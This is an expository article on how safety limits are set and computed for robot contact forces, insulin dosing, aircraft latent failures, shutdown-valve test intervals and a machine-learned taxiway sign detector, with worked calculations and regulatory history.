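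Repeated impacts below the ceiling may do more harm than continuous noise of the same energy. A Swedish study of hearing records from more than 81,000 construction workers found more hearing loss in groups exposed to impacts than in groups exposed to continuous noise with the same eight-hour average. But two smaller studies of forge and foundry workers found losses close to those predicted from energy alone. NIOSH counts impacts in the ordinary daily dose without a penalty, partly because nobody has established how large the penalty should be. If impacts do add extra harm, the 8 percent figure understates the risk at the 85 dBA limit for workers exposed to them.

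### Robots: brief contact and clamping

Some industrial robots work beside people without a fence. Their designers accept that a robot arm will sometimes touch someone, so they limit how hard it can push. The level of this hazard is the force and pressure on the body, and its duration depends on the kind of contact.

In brief (transient) contact, the robot bumps into a body part that is free to move away. Most such contacts last under half a second, according to COVR's test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object*. In clamping (quasi-static contact), the robot traps a hand or leg against something fixed. The companion protocol, *Test Mobile Platform for Collision with Fixed Object*, classes a contact as clamping if the force settles to a steady value after half a second.

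The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the umbrella body for workplace accident insurers, published limits for contact with robots at 29 points on the body. In its *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), the limits for brief contact are twice those for clamping, except on the head.

| Body region | Clamping force (newtons) | Clamping pressure (newtons per cm²) | Brief contact |
|---|---|---|---|
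| Face | 65 | 110 | No doubling |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 to 130 | No doubling |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | Double |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190 to 300 | Double |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220 to 250 | Double |

A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. A robot must meet both the force limit and the pressure limit, because a contact can be within one and still be dangerous. If a gripper presses on the back of a hand with 100 newtons through a corner with an area of 0.25 square centimetres, the force is within the limit but the pressure is 400 newtons per square centimetre, about twice what DGUV allows there. A padded arm spreads the load and keeps the pressure low, but it can still push hard enough to injure deeper tissue or knock someone over.

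Noise limits fall continuously as exposure gets longer, but robot contact limits have only this one step. A clamp that lasts two seconds and one that lasts a minute have the same limit, which is one reason DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free. The limits also don't add up contacts over a day, so a workplace complies even if the robot bumps a worker's forearm 200 times a shift, each time just under the limit. *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings* (Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues, 2025) points out that common test methods often ignore the duration of contact and the cumulative effect of repeated impacts.

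### The pain studies behind the contact limits

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz experiment, which DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises. Researchers pressed a small probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, steadily raising the force until it began to hurt. People differed widely. On the chewing muscle, for example, pain began at 15 newtons for the median volunteer, 9 for the most sensitive tenth and 26 for the least sensitive. The researchers saw only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements.

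DGUV set each pressure limit at the third quartile of the results, so about three in four volunteers had felt pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. Like 85 dBA, each limit allows some harm, though here the harm is brief pain and not permanent damage. DGUV's researchers based the force limits on 180 published sources instead, aiming to stay below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. The doubling for brief contact also comes from older literature, which suggested a factor of at least two.

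Later experiments support the doubling only as a rough average. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested 112 volunteers, using a slow press for clamping and a swinging pendulum for impact. They stopped when the contact became slightly painful. With a blunt, padded surface, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in clamping, and the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body. With a harder, squarer surface, the ratio for pressure averaged 2.8 and ranged from 1.4 to 5.6. A single factor of two is too high for some parts of the body and too low for others.

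The more serious disagreement is about the limits themselves. Behrens and colleagues propose a clamping limit of 60 newtons for the abdomen, where DGUV allows 110, and a pressure limit of 60 newtons per square centimetre for the palm, where DGUV allows 260. They repeated the Mainz procedure with 11 volunteers, and the Mainz pressures were on average nearly three times higher than theirs. They also found that the pressure Mainz reported for the abdomen implies a force of about 335 newtons, but the reported force was 36. Eleven people are too few to replace the old numbers, but the results of a Korean study of 90 men were much closer to the new results than to the Mainz ones.

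There is better evidence that the current limits for robots prevent injury than that they prevent pain. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load at which pain starts, and none of their volunteers was injured. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also found that pain began below the established limits, while the most that volunteers could bear was above them.

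### From a technical specification to a standard

The DGUV values first became international guidance in 2016, when the standards body ISO published its technical specification ISO/TS 15066. In February 2025, ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications, and according to Samarathunga and colleagues an annex takes its contact limits from the earlier specification. The European Union listed the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports. A manufacturer who follows the standard can now presume that a robot meets the safety requirements of EU machinery law that the standard covers. The limits do not yet reflect the newer experiments, which DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes as submitted to the standards committees for the next revision.

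A companion standard, ISO 10218-1, has a new class for weak robots, with moving parts of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. That force is below every force limit in the DGUV table, but it is more than three times the force at which the median Mainz volunteer felt pain at the jaw. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) wrongly cites the Mainz study for the claim that 50 newtons is below the level at which pain begins anywhere on the body. This error is easy to make by mistaking a limit for a pain-free level.

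The standard also excludes service robots and places open to the public, so it does not cover the hospital's linen cart, which shares a corridor with patients. The hospital therefore could not simply adopt the standard's limits. DGUV warns that results from healthy volunteers do not readily transfer to sick people.

### How engineers measure a contact

To check a robot, a test engineer puts a measuring device where a hand or arm might be and lets the robot hit it. The device contains a force sensor, a pressure-recording film, and a spring and padding that imitate the body part. DGUV specifies a spring stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre for the forehead, 75 for the hand and 10 for the abdomen. The engineer takes at least 1,000 readings a second because the peak can pass quickly. For clamping, the steady force must stay within the clamping limit, and any initial spike must stay within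 the limit for brief contact. A robot that exceeds either the force or the pressure limit fails, and the engineer lowers its speed or force settings or redesigns the parts that touch people.

The stiffness of the measuring device's spring matters because the same collision produces a higher force on a stiffer surface. If a moving arm delivers 0.4 joules to a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is the square root of 2 × 0.4 × k. That is about 245 newtons on the hand spring, which has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and about 141 on a spring of 25 newtons per millimetre. The *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from DGUV's research institute IFA, adjusts the limits for the device in use by matching the energy that the spring and the body part absorb. In its worked example, the limit at the back of the hand is 250 newtons on the hand spring. IFA recommends at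 least two measurements, one on a hard device and one on a soft one. It also says that many workplaces exceed the limits unnecessarily because the robot's safety parameters are set wrongly.

A measurement covers one robot doing one task. DGUV tells operators to inspect the system every year and to measure again after a new program, a different workpiece or a repair, since any of these can change the force of a collision.

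### Insulin: the share of a day below a level

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes produce almost none. An automated dosing system reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes, and its software adjusts the flow from an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within hours. Too little leaves glucose high, which can damage the eyes and kidneys over years. Since no device can hold glucose steady, doctors judge these systems by the share of time that glucose is above or below set levels.

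An international panel agreed on the usual glucose targets, which Battelino, Danne and colleagues set out in *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (2019). Levels are in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

| Glucose level | Target for most adults with diabetes | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 54 | Less than 1 percent | Under 15 minutes |
| Below 70 | Less than 4 percent | Under 1 hour |
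| 70 to 180 | More than 70 percent | Over 16 hours 48 minutes |
| Above 180 | Less than 25 percent | Under 6 hours |
| Above 250 | Less than 5 percent | Under 1 hour 12 minutes |

For older people and others at high risk from low glucose, the panel allows less than 1 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL and asks for only 50 percent in the middle range. It accepts more slow damage from high glucose to avoid sudden harm from low glucose.

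The link to long-term harm comes from a large American trial of the 1980s and 1990s. Beck, Bergenstal and colleagues (2019) reanalysed its finger-prick readings in *Validation of Time in Range as an Outcome Measure for Diabetes Clinical Trials*. For every 10 percentage points less time between 70 and 180, eye disease progressed at a 64 percent higher rate. The estimates used seven readings on one day every three months, far fewer than a modern sensor takes, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

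*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and colleagues, 2022) reports the main trial of whether one insulin dosing system works and is safe. The trial assigned 219 people aged 6 to 79 to the system and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor, for 13 weeks. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent with the system and stayed at 7.7 percent without it. Both groups spent practically the same amount of time with glucose below 54 mg/dL, so the system met the trial's requirement that it not be meaningfully worse than usual treatment on this measure.

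Severe low-glucose episodes, in which a person needs someone else's help, were more frequent with the system, however, at 17.7 per 100 person-years compared with 10.8 without it. There were only about ten episodes with the system and three without, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, two groups can spend the same share of time below a given glucose level and differ in how often people need help.

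The average does not show how the time below 54 mg/dL is distributed. One percent of two weeks is about 3 hours 20 minutes. One patient could reach that with 14 minutes a day, and another in a single night with no low readings on the other 13 days. The second patient is in far more danger. A group average has the same problem. If 95 patients spend 0.5 percent of their time below 54 and five spend 10.5 percent, the group averages exactly 1 percent, although those five are low for two and a half hours a day. The percentage also counts a reading of 53 the same as a reading of 35.

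A drafter can address each of these directly by capping the longest single episode, requiring a stated proportion of patients to meet the target individually, and setting a lower glucose level at which any reading counts as a breach. The last rule serves the same purpose as the peak ceiling for noise, because good control on other days does not make up for one very low night.

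## Limiting how long a hidden fault can last

Nobody notices a latent failure when it occurs, so people cannot track how long they have been exposed to it, as they can with a hazard that a sound meter or glucose sensor detects. For example, an aircraft's backup pump could seize in March, and the crew might not learn of it until the main pump fails in May or a mechanic tests the backup in June.

Nobody knows when a hidden fault began, so engineers limit the longest time it could have lasted, called the exposure time, τ. The FAA measures τ from when an item was last known to work to when it will next be known to work. In practice, this is usually the interval between checks.

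### Where λτ comes from

If a part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and a mechanic has just confirmed that it works, the probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small, this is almost exactly λt. For a part that fails on average once in a million hours, the exact probability after 1,000 hours is 0.0009995 and the approximation gives 0.001.

If mechanics check the part every τ hours and repair it when necessary, the probability that it is in a failed state starts at zero after each check and climbs in a nearly straight line until the next one. The average of a straight line that starts at zero is half its final value, so:

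**probability of being failed at the end of the interval ≈ λτ**

**average probability over the interval ≈ λτ / 2**

Both approximations overstate the risk, but only slightly when λτ is small. At λτ = 0.1 the true end value is 0.095, while at λτ = 1 the approximation is poor and the true value is 0.63. The end value gives the risk on the last flight before a check, which is the most dangerous, and the average determines how many accidents to expect over the life of a fleet.

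An example from MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk*, an article by a co-author of an aerospace industry standard on safety assessment, shows why the failure rate alone is not enough. Suppose a hidden fault leaves an aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe, and it arises 7 times in the life of the fleet. If each fault lasts 10 flights before mechanics find it, the fleet makes 70 flights in that condition. If each lasts 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000. The fault arises equally often in both cases, but the risk of catastrophe is 1,000 times higher in the second. (Faults that begin at random moments would last half the interval on average, which halves both totals and leaves the ratio unchanged.)

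Cutting the interval between checks to a tenth therefore does as much for safety as fitting a part that is ten times more reliable.

### What the FAA has required since 2024

American rules used to let the FAA certify an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a hazardous or catastrophic accident. They also did not require inspections for such faults, although manufacturers commonly scheduled them. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed both and revised § 25.1309, the regulation for equipment and systems on large aircraft, which also contains the severity ladder.

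Paragraph (b)(4) covers any latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must eliminate the failure as far as practical, or otherwise minimise how long it can last. The only exemption is for systems that would meet the usual probability limits even if the fault were already present.

Manufacturers usually eliminate a latent failure by making it visible, for example with a sensor and a warning light. The warning can fail silently too, so the FAA asks manufacturers to consider the fault and the failed warning together. If the combination would be catastrophic, the one-in-a-billion limit applies to it. Where a continuous warning is impractical, the FAA prefers tests that run when the system powers up or before the first flight of the day. It regards scheduled maintenance at long intervals as a poor substitute.

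The regulation does not put a number on "minimise". The FAA's 2022 proposal would have limited the probability of each latent failure to 1 in 1,000 between inspections, unless the manufacturer showed that this was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the same limit would apply to a latent failure regardless of how many other failures had to coincide with it, whether one or four.

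The FAA agreed and moved the figure into its guidance. A manufacturer can now show that it has minimised a failure by keeping λτ at or below 1/1,000, or by showing that the failure cannot last more than one flight. Garmin's objection was reasonable, but the change leaves more to negotiation between the manufacturer and the agency.

The regulation keeps the 1/1,000 limit for the most dangerous cases, catastrophes that need only two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. Under paragraph (b)(5), the manufacturer must show that adding more protection, such as another backup, is impractical. It must also show that, once a hidden (latent) failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe is "remote", about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. Finally, for each active failure, the probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with it to cause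 the catastrophe must add up to no more than 1/1,000.

The limit on remaining risk caps the danger of a flight that takes off with the hidden fault, and the limit of 1/1,000 caps the share of flights that do so. A design exactly at both limits would have a risk of 10^-5 × 10^-3 = 10^-8 per hour. This is ten times the overall limit of 10^-9 for a catastrophic failure condition, so manufacturers must meet the overall limit as well.

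The calculation holds only if the checks it assumes are carried out, so the FAA also requires manufacturers to write any necessary checks into the aircraft's maintenance instructions as binding limitations. Otherwise an airline could lengthen the interval between checks to save money without knowing that it had raised the odds of a crash.

### A worked case

Suppose an aircraft has a main valve and a backup valve, and losing both destroys the aircraft. The backup fails silently at a rate of 10^-6 per hour. Under the 1/1,000 limit, the backup can go up to 1,000 hours between checks, because 10^-6 × 1,000 = 1/1,000.

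The main valve fails at 10^-5 per hour, which just meets the limit on remaining risk. Catastrophe happens when the main valve fails while the backup is already dead, so the average rate is

**(10^-6 × τ / 2) × 10^-5 per hour**

Setting this equal to 10^-9 gives τ = 200 hours, so the backup needs checks five times as often as the 1/1,000 limit alone would require. The FAA's guidance uses a more cautious shortcut that multiplies by the full λτ instead of the average, which halves the permitted interval to 100 hours.

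The table repeats the calculation for main valves of different reliability, using the average.

| Failure rate of the main valve, per hour | Interval allowed by the 10^-9 limit | Interval allowed by the 1/1,000 limit | Longest permitted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 20 hours | 1,000 hours | None, because the remaining risk is too high |
| 10^-5 | 200 hours | 1,000 hours | 200 hours |
| 2 × 10^-6 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
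| 10^-7 | 20,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

The last row shows what the 1/1,000 limit adds. If the main valve is very reliable, the overall limit alone would let the backup go unchecked for 20,000 hours. By then, about 1 aircraft in 50 would be flying without a working backup, and passengers on those aircraft would depend entirely on the main valve being as reliable as estimated.

The FAA gives a similar example, which combines an active failure at 10^-7 per hour with a latent one at 4 × 10^-6 per hour that mechanics check for every 1,000 hours. The combination meets the overall limit, but the design does not comply because the latent failure has a probability of 4/1,000. Checking every 250 hours would reduce that probability to 1/1,000 and make the design compliant.

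In another pair from the same example, mechanics check the latent part every 10 hours, so it is almost never in a failed state, but the active part fails at a rate of 2 × 10^-5 per hour. The FAA rejects this pair because a flight that did take off with the hidden fault would be too dangerous. More frequent checks would not fix this, so the manufacturer would need a more reliable active part or another layer of protection.

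The limits apply to sums, so a manufacturer cannot comply by dividing a risk into small pieces. In the FAA's example, the same latent failure can also combine with a second active failure, which has a rate of 10^-5 per hour. The second active failure would just meet the limit alone, but the two active failures total 3 × 10^-5 per hour, three times the limit.

If a part fails mainly because of take-offs and landings, the FAA tells manufacturers to count τ in flights.

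### When time spent failed determines strength

Some aircraft have systems that reduce the load on the wings, for example by moving control surfaces when a gust hits. If such a system fails, the next gust loads the wing more heavily. Designers could make every wing strong enough to do without the system, but then the system would save little weight. Under § 25.302, which the FAA added in 2024, the strength they must provide depends on how much time aircraft spend with the system failed:

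**Q = T × P**

T is the average number of hours spent in the failed condition, and P is the probability of the failure per hour. Their product, Q, is roughly the fraction of flying time that aircraft spend in that condition. The designer multiplies the loads expected during the rest of a flight after a failure by a factor of safety that depends on Q. If P is above 1 in 1,000 per hour, the factor is 1.5 however quickly the crew or mechanics respond.

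Suppose the system fails at a rate of 10^-6 per hour. If a warning light comes on and mechanics repair the fault after landing, the fault might last two hours, so Q is 2 × 10^-6. If the fault stays hidden until a check done every 1,000 hours, it lasts 500 hours on average and Q is 5 × 10^-4, which is 250 times as high.

The difference matters because a severe gust has to coincide with the failure. In its guidance on § 25.1309, the FAA accepts 10^-5 per flight hour as the probability of meeting the strongest gust or turbulence that the design must allow for. Multiplying this by Q gives 2 × 10^-11 per hour with the warning light and 5 × 10^-9 without it. The manufacturer can respond with a stronger wing, a more reliable system or earlier detection, but the aircraft must warn the crew of any failure that brings the factor of safety below 1.25.

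### Flying with known faults

SAE International's *Guidelines for Time-Limited-Dispatch (TLD) Analysis for Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2018) describes the usual way to limit how long an aircraft may fly with a known fault in its engine controls. Time-limited dispatch lets a fault-tolerant system run for a set number of hours with faults in its redundant parts. An airline can then finish the day's flights and repair the engine control at a base with the right parts, instead of cancelling a flight at a remote airport.

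EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 03-2005* records the conditions the European Union's aviation regulator settled on for the practice in about 2007. With the fault present, the engine must still meet its requirements for control, restarting in flight and resistance to threats such as ice, birds and lightning. No further single failure in the control system may cause a hazardous engine effect. The rate at which engines lose thrust control, averaged over all aircraft in the fleet with and without faults, must stay within its limit.

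A simplified calculation shows how that average leads to a number of hours. Suppose an engine control has two computer channels, each failing at 5 × 10^-5 per hour, and the fleet's limit is 10 losses of thrust control per million hours. Faults that disable both channels at once already use up 8 of the 10. One channel or the other fails at 10^-4 per hour, and the probability that the survivor fails within the next τ hours is 5 × 10^-5 × τ. The remaining 2 per million hours then allow:

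**10^-4 × (5 × 10^-5 × τ) = 2 × 10^-6, so τ = 400 hours**

To allow for uncertainty in the analysis, EASA expected the calculation to cover twice the interval a manufacturer requested, so this manufacturer could request 200 hours. EASA had also proposed fixed limits of 125 and 250 hours, but Rolls-Royce objected that these added a second safety margin for the same uncertainties. In response, EASA kept the fixed limits only as defaults for manufacturers without supporting data. It also acknowledged that regulators had accepted other figures, such as 300 hours, with adequate justification.

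Risk differs greatly between flights, which the fleet average does not show. In the example, an aircraft flying on one channel loses thrust control on that engine at a rate of more than 5 × 10^-5 per hour, over five times the fleet's limit. The rule that no further single failure may have hazardous effects is therefore at least as important as the average.

A hidden fault can begin at any point between inspections, so EASA counts half the interval as the average exposure. A known fault can last for the whole time permitted for repair, because the airline starts counting when it finds the fault. An inspection every 400 hours therefore gives the same average exposure as a repair 200 hours after a warning.

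Sometimes the exposure limit should be zero hours. After an engine on an aircraft in service went to high thrust without a command from the crew, investigators traced a danger to degrading solder under a microprocessor in the control computer of certain General Electric engines. In November 2024, the FAA proposed keeping its ban on dispatching aircraft that display certain status messages under specified conditions.

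### Test intervals for shutdown systems

Chemical plants and refineries depend on equipment that stands idle for most of its life. When pressure in a vessel rises too far, for example, a valve must close. If the valve has stuck, nobody finds out until a test or an emergency. Engineers rate such a system by its average probability of failure on demand, which for a single valve is the same average as before:

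**average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2**

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that the system's own diagnostics miss, and τ is the time between full tests. A valve with λ = 2 × 10^-6 per hour and a yearly test (8,760 hours) has an average probability of 0.0088, or about 1 in 114, of being failed when it is needed. If the plant needs the valve once in ten years, the valve will fail to close in an emergency about once in 1,140 years. Testing every three months reduces that to about once in 4,600 years.

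This holds only while emergencies are much rarer than tests. If the plant needed the valve every day, an emergency would reveal almost every failure before the next test could, and the accident rate would approach λ. Testing would then prevent few accidents, and the plant would need a more reliable valve.

Two valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow, are much more reliable than one. Protection is lost only if both fail, so the probability of losing it by time t is (λt)², and the average over the interval is (λτ)²/3. For yearly tests that is about 1 in 9,800. Squaring the single-valve average would give about 1 in 13,000, which understates the risk because both valves are most likely to have failed just before the same test. Testing them six months apart would reduce this effect.

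### Counting how often a fault arises or how long it is present

Engineers disagree about what a limit "per flight hour" means for a hidden fault. Some take it to mean how often the fault arises per flight hour. Others take it to mean the probability that the fault is present on a given flight, divided by the average length of a flight.

Whether a hidden fault meets its limit can depend on whether we count how often it arises or how likely it is to be present. For example, a fault might arise at a rate of 10^-6 per hour on an aircraft that makes five-hour flights and is checked for the fault every 10,000 hours. If the fault is a major failure condition by itself, its limit is about 10^-5 per hour. The rate at which it arises is a tenth of that limit. But the average probability that it is present is 0.005 per flight, or 10^-3 per flight hour, which is 100 times the limit.

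The FAA's guidance supports both counting how often a condition occurs and counting how often it is present. It defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a condition is likely to occur in the life of the fleet, divided by the fleet's total hours. But its appendix on the calculation includes the probability that a part had already failed before the flight began, which makes sense only if the condition's presence is counted.

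MathPages argues that a condition "occurs" on every flight on which it exists, and that counting those flights is the only meaningful measure. The article traces the confusion between this count and the number of times a condition arises to older analyses, which dealt mostly with failures that take effect at once. The two counts agree for those failures, because a catastrophe arises once and is present on one flight.

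Counting how often a fault arises gives an ordinary rate that engineers can compare with repair records, whereas the probability that the fault is present, divided by flight length, is not a rate of anything. MathPages defends the division as a convention that puts short-haul and long-haul aircraft on the same basis.

MathPages has the better argument on the main point. The fault that arises 7 times has the same rate whether the fleet makes 70 or 70,000 dangerous flights, so the rate cannot measure the danger. The 1/1,000 limit in the 2024 rule also limits the probability that the fault is present, since λτ is that probability at the end of the interval. The disagreement doesn't affect the valve calculation, because the crash happens once, at a rate that already includes the time the backup spends failed. It matters for conditions that stay entirely hidden, such as the loss of a warning.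 Setting separate maximums for λ and τ can avoid the dispute in those cases.

### When λτ misleads

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but parts wear out. The FAA tells manufacturers to use the steady rate that applies after early defects have shown up and before wear begins, and to set replacement times for parts that would wear out within the aircraft's life. If a seal fails at 10^-6 per hour when fairly new but at 10^-5 after 20,000 hours, a check every 1,000 hours gives λτ = 1/1,000 at first and 1/100 later. Checks don't reverse wear, so to keep λτ at 1/1,000, the manufacturer must either shorten the interval to 100 hours as the seal ages or require a new seal at 20,000 hours.

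Shared causes introduce a larger error into the calculation, because multiplying two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. A leaking fluid, a small fire or a lost power supply can disable a part and its backup together, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. Suppose 5 percent of the failures in the pair of shutdown valves affect both valves at once. That adds about 0.00044 (0.05 × 0.0088) to the pair's average probability of failure, raising it from about 1 in 9,800 to about 1 in 1,900. Most of the risk now comes from shared causes, so a third identical valve would help very little.

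The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It generally prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a small λτ cannot make such a design acceptable. Wear can also be a shared cause, because similar parts under similar loads tend to age together. The agency asks manufacturers to consider the ageing of such pairs when they schedule maintenance.

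Checks are imperfect too. Suppose a test finds 90 percent of the ways in which a part can fail, and the other 10 percent stay hidden for the aircraft's whole life of 40,000 hours. With λ = 10^-6 and a test every 1,000 hours, the average probability that the part is in a failed state is

**0.9 × (10^-6 × 1,000 / 2) + 0.1 × (10^-6 × 40,000 / 2) = 0.00045 + 0.002 = 0.00245**

This is almost five times the 0.0005 that the simple formula gives. Testing twice as often would lower it by only 9 percent, because most of the risk comes from faults that the test never finds. One thorough test halfway through the aircraft's life would lower it by about 40 percent.

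A check can also cause a fault. If mechanics leave the part in a failed state after 1 check in 2,000, that adds 0.0005 to the average, as much as the random failures do, and shortening the interval cannot remove it. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on maintenance errors, so this term rarely appears in the calculation. Instead, the agency lets a manufacturer exceed the 1/1,000 guideline when meeting it would require complex or invasive work between flights. A less frequent check in a proper workshop may leave the aircraft safer, even though λτ is higher.

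## Turning a hazard budget into an error rate for a learned component

An airline can estimate how often a valve fails from its records of past failures. There are no such records for a learned component because it doesn't break. After training, it gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, and a copy in another aircraft makes the same mistakes. Its errors are random only because nobody knows which images the camera will capture. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) treats the share of incoming images that a network gets wrong as its probability of failure. Engineers can then work backwards from a limit on harm to a limit on that share.

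### From the alert to the detector

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, uses the example of a warning system for taxiing aircraft. A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, a neural network looks for No Entry signs, and the system alerts the pilots when they approach a restricted area. Pai adapted the example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

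The pilots still have to look for the signs, and the alert is there in case they are distracted. A missing or false alert therefore counts as a minor failure, which the FAA limits to 10^-3 per flight hour. Alerts can fail for several reasons, including broken hardware, so the analysts divided the limit among the causes with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could produce it. They allotted 4 × 10^-4 per flight to signs that the detector misses. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so they halved this to 2 × 10^-4 per sign, or one miss in 5,000.

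Dividing by the number of signs makes the result a limit per sign, although Pai calls it a limit per taxi operation. The calculation that follows also deals with one sign at a time. The distinction matters to a supplier because a detector that just meets the limit per sign would miss a sign on about one flight in 2,500.

The budget also depends on pilots continuing to look for signs themselves. EASA (2026) warns in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* that people may trust such systems too much. If crews came to rely on the alert, a missed sign could count as a major failure, for which the limit per flight hour is 100 times lower.

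### Why there is time for about 12 images

An alert is useful only if the aircraft can still stop. At 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds that Pai allows for the pilot to react. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 20 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres for the detection itself:

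**(85 − 46 − 20) metres ÷ 15.4 metres per second ≈ 1.2 seconds**

Pai uses a 12-image window from Dmitriev and colleagues but doesn't repeat the camera's rate, which works out to about ten images a second from these figures.

Small changes in the assumptions change the window a lot. If the pilot takes 4 seconds to react, the system has time for only two images. If the aircraft brakes half as hard, it needs 86 metres to stop and the system has no time. At 20 knots, the window lasts 4.4 seconds, enough for about 44 images, so a lower speed limit near restricted areas could help a weak detector a lot.

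### Six detections in twelve

The network labels each image as a hit, meaning that it found the sign, or a miss. Conventional code then applies a confirmation rule: if at least 6 of the 12 images are hits, in any order, the system confirms the sign. It overlooks a sign only when the network misses it in 7 or more images. If each image has the same miss rate p and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of that:

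**P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed over i = 7 to 12**

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 10^-7 × 0.9^5, or about 4.7 × 10^-5. The terms for eight to twelve misses add 0.3 × 10^-5, so the total is about 5 × 10^-5, a quarter of the budget.

| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign | Share of the budget |
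|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 × 10^-7 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 5 × 10^-5 | 25% |
| 12.4% | 2 × 10^-4 | 100% |
| 15% | 7 × 10^-4 | About 3 times the budget |
| 20% | 4 × 10^-3 | About 20 times the budget |

A network that misses one image in ten can therefore support a system that misses one sign in 20,000. But the margin is thin. A miss rate of 12.4 percent per image uses up the whole hazard budget, and at 20 percent the system misses signs nearly 80 times as often as at 10 percent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent.

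If the system needed only 5 hits, the network could miss about 17 percent of images and stay within the budget, while a rule of 7 hits would allow only about 8 percent. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 5 hits and a miss rate of up to 19 percent, using a less exact formula. Under the binomial formula, that combination misses about 4 signs in 10,000, twice Pai's budget.

An easier rule also makes false alerts more likely. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 10 percent of images that contain none, again independently. Under the rule of 6 hits, about one 12-image window in 1,850 would produce a false alert. A ten-minute taxi contains 500 such windows, so nearly one taxi in four would have a false alert. With 5 hits, false alerts would be eight times as frequent, and pilots might start to ignore them. Pai leaves false detections out of the calculation and acknowledges that this makes the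 requirements too optimistic.

Pai adds a requirement that the share of misses within a window not exceed 18.7 percent. That limit is the average number of misses at a 10 percent rate plus one standard deviation, divided by 12, and it allows two misses but not three. A network that exactly meets the 10 percent requirement would still have three or more misses in about one window in nine. Tracking the share over many windows could give operators an early sign of trouble, but a single window above the limit is weak evidence of a problem.

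### How many test images

Engineers cannot observe the network's true miss rate. They can measure its rate on a test set, and chance will make the two differ. Pai requires a measured rate of at most 10 percent and a true rate of at most 12.4 percent, and allows half the gap between them, 1.2 percentage points, for error in the measurement. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, then gives the number of test images:

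**n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)**

Here ε is the allowed measurement error, 0.012, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error, which Pai sets at 1 in 1,000. The numerator is about 7.6 and the denominator is 0.000288, so the test needs at least **26,393 images**. A network with a true miss rate above 11.2 percent would then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a measured miss rate of 10 percent or lower.

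Halving the allowed error would quadruple the number of images. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it assumes almost nothing about the data, and Pai notes that other methods could justify smaller samples. The usual normal approximation gives a sample size of about 6,800 images here.

Both numbers are counts of independent images from the conditions the aircraft will meet. A camera taking ten images a second records 26,393 images in 44 minutes of taxiing, but this would not be an adequate test because successive frames show the same sign in the same light and add little new information. A team that took one image from each approach to a sign would need 26,393 approaches.

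### When the misses come together

The confirmation rule depends even more on independence. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is unreadable in every frame because its paint has faded or the low sun shines into the camera. The system will miss those signs, so its failure rate is at least 10^-3, five times the budget, however well the network reads the others. The unreadable signs would add only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per image, so a network with a 9.9 percent miss rate on the other signs would still pass at 10 percent.

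Correlated errors can exceed the hazard budget even when no sign is completely unreadable. Suppose it rains during a tenth of all taxis, and the network misses 30 percent of images in rain and just under 8 percent in dry weather, for an average of 10 percent, as required. In rain, the system misses about 4 percent of signs. Across all weather, it misses about 1 in 260 signs, which is 19 times the budget.

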